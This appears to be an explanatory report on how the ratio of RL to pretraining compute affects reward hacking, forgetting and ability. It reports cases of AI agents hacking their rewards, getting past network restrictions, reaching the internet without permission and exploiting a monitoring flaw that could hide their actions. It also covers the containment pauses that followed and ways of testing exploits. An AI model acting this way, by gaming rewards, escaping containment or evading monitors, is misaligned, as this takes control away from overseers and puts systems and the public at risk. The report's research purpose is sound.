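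Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misalignment in tasks where it acted as an agent. The researchers got better results by telling the model in its prompt during RL that hacking was acceptable in this setting, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

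The amount of RL was essentially the same with either prompt, so the ratio cannot explain the difference. The result closely resembles the earlier finding about insecure code, but it comes from real RL environments instead of imitation. The researchers described the hacks in advance, so their experiment does not show how much RL a model would need to find them unaided.

Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's recent system cards cover misalignment in general, as scored by automated tests, so they do not continue the earlier series on hard-coding. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger:

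| Model | Automated misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

This is what one would expect if heavy pretraining made it harder for RL to push a model off course, provided Anthropic gave all four models a similar amount of RL. But a developer may well use more RL compute for its largest models, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute could then be the same in every row. Kaplan adds that the models have become more aware of being evaluated, which complicates the comparison. He also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more RL, where flawed reward environments can directly lead agents to chase scores.

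### The pauses

After OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack to its own agents, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these abilities gradually. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after tightening isolation and monitoring.

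An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI conceded that such signals could have triggered an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The second pause came after a research model in training got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live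 internet.

Axios reported that Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during testing before release. At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI said it paused because it needed better containment, monitoring and alignment, and did not mention the balance between RL and pretraining. The pauses delayed RL but need not have reduced the total amount, and they may have made RL use more compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent of the compute used by the inference being monitored. Generating rollouts accounts for 2 of the 8 FLOP per parameter per token in the standard count, so monitoring all of them would add about 5 per cent to RL's FLOP. A company might or might not include this in the RL compute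 it reports.

### Why the ratio cannot be isolated

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the pretraining data, the grading of rollouts and the monitoring, and probably improved the base model. It also reportedly changed the architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped Transformer, a network that can pass a token through the same layers several times. To estimate such a model's compute, outsiders need the number of passes as well as the number of parameters and tokens, because the standard formula counts each parameter once.

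Only OpenAI knows even whether the ratio rose or fell from Sol to Astra. If pretraining improved faster than RL grew, Astra had a lower ratio than Sol, and its better results on OpenAI's tests would support the concern about high ratios. If RL grew faster, the same results would count against that concern.

Growing ability is a further complication. A more skilled model solves more of its training tasks as intended, so it gains less by cheating, but it can also find flaws that a weaker model would miss, such as the previously unknown vulnerabilities that the July agents chained together.

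The effect of extra RL on hacking is hard to separate from the effect of the companies' fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their graders and environments because they had seen hacking, so the models with the most RL have probably also had the most work done on their rewards. A falling rate of hacking may mean that the fixes worked in spite of the extra RL. The tests have changed too, often in response to the latest incident, and monitoring has been imperfect. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in 2026 had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

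METR has asked for investigations that could separate some of these causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants answered after a serious incident, including whether particular RL runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. To test the effect of the ratio itself, investigators would also need to know how much compute went into each saved version of a model, and they would need a fixed set of tests that OpenAI or Anthropic had not used in training.

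## Open-model experiments that vary the amount of reinforcement learning

Researchers who use small open models can train the same base model by RL for different lengths of time and test the versions saved along the way, which outsiders who study company releases cannot do. Some have also varied the amount of pretraining, to compare ways of dividing the same compute between pretraining and RL.

### Whether RL adds abilities

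Cursor's best-of-K test did not settle whether RL had taught Composer 2 anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure, called pass@k, to several model families. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@128 is the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained by RL on mathematics. With a single attempt per problem, the RL-trained versions did better, in one case by nearly 30 per cent. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems at k = 128.

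A made-up example shows how the two results can both be true. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on another 20. After RL, it has a 70 per cent chance on 60 problems and none on the other 40. Its accuracy has risen from 4 to 42 per cent, but with 28 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more of them. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one of their models, where RL increased both the number of problems with a success rate near 100 per cent and the number with a success rate of zero.

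With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct mathematical answer by luck, so the researchers read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had 25 problems that it solved in less than 5 per cent of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model for 23. Programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, gave the same overall result.

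Yue and colleagues also ran their own RL on 2,000 problems. Accuracy on those problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while pass@256 steadily fell. Switching among six RL algorithms made little difference. Using 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still had a higher pass@k at large k. They left open whether a much longer run would change the result.

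Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that a longer run, called ProRL, produced new abilities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe it as about 2,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The model rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. ProRL differed from the runs that Yue and colleagues studied both in its length and in its use of a KL penalty, entropy controls and policy resets to keep training stable.

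The two groups also tested different tasks. Pretraining data contains a lot of school mathematics and ordinary programming, whereas some of ProRL's gains came on synthetic puzzles that base models handle badly. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested whether this difference could explain the disagreement in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used a program to generate arithmetic word problems that need a chosen number of operations, and pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used RL to train copies of the model on problems with different ranges of operation counts, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

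On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, as ProRL would suggest, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 per cent when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward hardly rose, presumably because the model succeeded too rarely to give RL much to reinforce. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, in which problems usually get harder as the model improves.

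RL also needed enough relevant examples in pretraining to build on. Zhang and colleagues wrote the same arithmetic into two kinds of story, such as one about a zoo and one about a school. When the second kind was missing from pretraining or made up only 0.1 per cent of it, RL could not extend the model's skill to those stories. When it made up 1 per cent, RL succeeded on problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples of that kind had only two.

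Given these results, whether an ability counts as new is a matter of degree. In Byrnes's example of a twenty-step problem, the base model already knows every step but would fail any feasible pass@k test.

### How a policy can narrow without moving far

The loss of solvable problems need not involve much drift. Suppose a base model uses method A in 90 per cent of attempts and method B in 10 per cent, and RL raises A's share to 99.99 per cent. The new policy's KL divergence from the base model is

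0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.9) + 0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.1) ≈ 0.10 nats.

This is about a hundredth of the divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed GPT-2 for one passage. But if a problem can be solved only by method B, the base model will almost certainly solve it within 256 attempts, while the new policy has a 2.5 per cent chance of doing so.

The new policy's answers would also be predictable to the base model, which already used method A most of the time. Yue and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. For each of two competition problems, they collected 16 answers each from a base model and its RL-trained version. The RL-trained version's answers were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of its own answers. Two problems are a small sample, but the result fits the example.

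Researchers often track narrowing through entropy, the average of −ln π(y) over a policy's choices, which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. In the example it falls from 0.33 to 0.001 nats. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the effect depends on problem difficulty. On problems that the model could already solve in 30 to 60 per cent of its attempts, entropy could collapse early and training stalled. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty gave the best reward there. On problems that the model solved in at most one attempt in 16, the same two terms destabilised training, and reward was higher without them.

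Falling entropy explains only part of the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model, which makes its word choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one. More random word choices may not bring back a method that the model has almost stopped using.

A KL penalty did not preserve the lost methods either. With a weight of 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. In the example, a penalty of that weight would reduce the narrower policy's reward by only 0.0001 points, too little to matter. This explains why the penalty did not help, but not why pass@128 was lower. The KL divergence in the example would be 0.60 nats instead of 0.10 if it were computed in the direction that VPT used, because that direction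 weights method B by how often the base model used it.

### Forgetting compared with supervised fine-tuning

RL can also damage skills unrelated to the training task, as it did in InstructGPT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this damage with the damage from supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They used a pass-or-fail reward with no KL penalty, and trained dozens of models with different settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially, and the gap was widest in mathematics.

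The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained one, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this in a small network that first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could score perfectly. The KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of its parameter changes accounted for 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, KL accounted for 71 per cent.

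The best version of this measure uses the same direction as VPT's penalty, the one that registers the loss of method B most strongly.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to the text it learns from. RL raises or lowers the probability of answers the model itself wrote, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers from other sources. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as DeepSeek's algorithm. In the small network, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the base model's own choices caused even less forgetting than RL.

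They also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with pass-or-fail rewards converges to the policy closest to its starting point among all the policies that always succeed. When the model can represent it, this policy is the base model with its failures removed, and its KL divergence from the base model is ln(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate. That is 0.7 nats if the base model succeeds half the time, 2.3 if one time in ten, and 6.9 if one time in a thousand. By this result, harder tasks take the policy further from the base model even if RL is as conservative as possible.

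In the toy calculation in the first section, forty updates raised the exploit's share from 1 to 97 per cent. Under the theorem, it would settle at 1/50.5, or about 2 per cent, because the 49.5 per cent of attempts that were genuine programs and passed earn as much as the exploit. The results differ because the toy calculation assumes that training cannot learn which genuine attempts will pass. Real training should fall somewhere between the two. If genuine attempts passed only once in a thousand, the exploit's share would be about 91 per cent even under the theorem.

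*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than RL. The researchers had expected the opposite, because RL in effect minimises a KL divergence that tolerates dropping whole kinds of answer. In their simulations with simple bell-shaped distributions, RL did forget more than supervised fine-tuning when the starting policy had a single peak, but it forgot less when the policy had several, which they consider closer to a language model.

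InstructGPT does not fit this picture, since its scores on reading tests fell further during RL than during supervised fine-tuning. The type of reward may explain the difference. A pass-or-fail reward gives no further training signal once every attempt passes, but InstructGPT's reward model always scored some answers above others, so training continued to push the model to change. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly by training the same model with both kinds of reward.

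Supervised fine-tuning can also add abilities that RL does not. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts (k). Training on a stronger model's reasoning, as Nvidia and Microsoft did, may therefore add more ability and move the model further from its base than RL alone would.

### Dividing a fixed budget

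Zhang and colleagues also varied RL's share of a compute budget equal to about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Starting from the same pretrained model, they compared continued pretraining alone, RL alone, and mixtures that gave RL 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the budget. Every version trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The mixture with 20 per cent RL had the best pass@1 on problems of that length, while the mixture with 80 per cent did best on problems with 15 to 20 operations. On these longer problems, a mixture beat RL alone by 10.8 per cent, so some continued pretraining was still useful.

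Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also varied the amount of pretraining. They built language models that read and write only chess moves, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and pretrained them on human games from Lichess. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. For four model sizes, the researchers trained 8 to 11 versions with different amounts of pretraining for 1,000 to 5,000 RL steps each.

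They could then find the best way to divide any total compute budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones. Ignoring the fine-tuning stage, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute rose from about 0.05 to about 0.47. With little pretraining, the model solved too few puzzles for RL to be efficient. As pretraining increased, further pretraining brought diminishing gains.

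This supports the suggestion by one of Byrnes's readers that companies put more compute into RL because pretraining has diminishing returns. But the rising share applies to a model of fixed size, and a company with a larger budget can also pretrain a larger model.

The best division of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the measure. The figures above are for pass@1. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, so more pretraining could be the better use of the same compute. A developer who wants one reliable answer would choose a higher ratio of RL to pretraining compute than one who wants a model that can find many different solutions.

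The models' moves help to explain the flat scores. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had hardly ever chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Shen and colleagues therefore found evidence in a single set of models for both sides of the argument between Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team.

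Each tenfold increase in RL compute also raised the score more for models with more pretraining, and a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its score after RL. The pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Cursor had reported a similar result from three versions of one model, but Shen and colleagues' evidence is much more convincing because it covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

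### A curve that levels off

A developer deciding how much RL to buy needs to know what the next tenfold increase will bring. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted the share of attempts that pass, R, to the compute spent on RL, C, with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the midpoint, where the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B determines how steeply the curve rises near the midpoint.

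| RL compute, relative to the midpoint | Share of total gain, B = 1 | Share of total gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.33 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

The middle of the curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale. A model near its midpoint would therefore show the steady gain per tenfold increase in compute that Ord read from OpenAI's charts, and the ceiling can't be estimated from that gain. Shen and colleagues make the same point about their own runs, which were too short to fit a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line instead.

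Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and its predictions for the rest closely matched the results. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two or three times the range of the fitted data, compared with a hundred times in Zheng and colleagues' work on Starpilot and Craftax.

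The ceiling depends on the whole training method as well as the base model. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The program that writes answers and the one that learns from them had been giving slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, a kind of mismatch DeepSeek also had to correct in V3.2. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Model size mattered too, since the mixture-of-experts model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so these differences are unlikely to be noise.

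Cheng and colleagues asked how to spend a given amount of RL compute, which they measured in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

The experiments used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem increased with the budget and then levelled off. In one sweep that went up to 2,048, the best number at large budgets was still 512. Extra rollouts mainly made the model more consistent on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. Khatri and colleagues had seen almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem, but they kept the total number of rollouts per update fixed and tested a much narrower range.

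Equal amounts of RL can therefore involve very different amounts of training pressure. Suppose two developers each generate 16.8 million rollouts, using 32 problems per update. The first uses 8 rollouts per problem and makes about 65,000 updates, while the second uses 512 and makes about 1,000. Cheng and colleagues increase the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, with the square root of the number of rollouts per update. Under that rule, the second developer's updates would be about eight times as large, but the first developer would make 64 times as many. The two models would have the same compute ratio but could end up at quite different distances from their base model.

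### Performance outside the training tasks

A run can follow the predicted curve even after the model stops improving on other tests. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, this pass rate kept rising while scores on separate mathematics benchmarks stagnated early, which matches the definition of reward overfitting used here. Larger batches avoided the overfitting and also raised the curve's ceiling. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how they used RL compute, much as training on more levels cured overfitting in CoinRun.

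Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar gap between the reward and the intended skill. A model can reach the right answer to a word problem through faulty steps, and an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would reinforce those steps. Giving part of the reward for correct steps reduced structural errors in the models' reasoning and raised pass@1 by 4 to 5 per cent on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Some improvement was to be expected, because the test also required every step to be right. Checking every step is also much easier in generated arithmetic than in a large software project.

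In the same set of experiments, a model pretrained mostly on one kind of story and then trained with RL only on the other kind kept its performance on the first. Both kinds shared the same arithmetic, though, so this was a milder test of whether RL damages skills it leaves out than InstructGPT's training, which reduced the model's translation skill.

These studies are better evidence about accuracy and forgetting than about deliberate exploits, because a model that only writes solutions to mathematics problems cannot change a clock or search a disk for deleted code. OpenAI's review of its research model is more direct evidence about exploits that become more common within a single run, although OpenAI trained the model and the review has no comparison run with repaired scorers.

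### Distance from company runs

The largest of these experiments is close in scale to what a company might have run in early 2025. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours, about the same as the 101,000 used for R1-Zero, though on newer chips and with a much smaller model. But if half of the 246 million GPU-hours that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a later system, went to RL, that was more than a thousand times as many as Khatri and colleagues used.

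The findings could differ in either direction for larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know whether KL divergence still predicts forgetting at the scale of leading models. Yue and colleagues suspect that current RL fails to produce new kinds of reasoning partly because models answer in one turn without interacting with an environment. AI companies' agents now spend hours using tools, which could let them discover more during RL, including more flaws in the scorer.

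An experiment on exploits would not need to be that large. Shen and colleagues have released their chess models and code, so other researchers could add a deliberate flaw to the puzzle scorer, train versions with different amounts of pretraining, and count how often each one uses the flaw as RL continues. Repeating the runs with the flaw repaired would let them vary the compute ratio and the reward quality separately, which is not possible with any of the company releases.
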